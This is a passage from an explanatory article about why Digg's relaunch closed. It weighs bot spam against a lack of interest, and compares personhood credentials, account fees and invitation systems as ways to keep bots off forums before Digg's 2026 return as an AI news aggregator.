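The closure had other causes besides bots. Mezzell wrote that Digg had underestimated how loyal people are to the communities they already have, and Reuters reported both the bot problem and Digg's failure to find a market. The statement does not show which mattered more. Digg also had some reason to emphasize bots, because they are a less embarrassing explanation than a lack of interest.

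A personhood credential would have suited Digg's votes better than its comments, because votes only need to be limited to one per person, which a credential can enforce. It would also have made the tens of thousands of bans harder to evade. But Digg was a new site already struggling to attract people, and requiring them to visit an Orb first would probably have deterred too many.

Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit and had bought Digg back with Rose, seemed torn about this. Eight days after Digg closed, he wrote in response to Reddit's plans that something had to be done about fake content, but that he didn't know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors".

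Small forums can use cheaper checks, such as account fees and invitations. In the Slashdot discussion under sdinfoserv's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), one reader praised the forum Something Awful, which charges $10 for an account, and said it had mostly kept out spam and bots. Another mentioned Lobsters, where newcomers need an invitation and the site records who invited them. Neither method proves that a person is behind an account, and a fee excludes people who can't pay. But $10 is more than 100 times the price of a new Reddit account, and a bot operator has to pay it again after every ban.

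Digg relaunched in May 2026 as an AI news aggregator. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom it chose by their connections on X. Because Digg now relies on the judgement of people who are already well known, it has much less need to check whether strangers are real.
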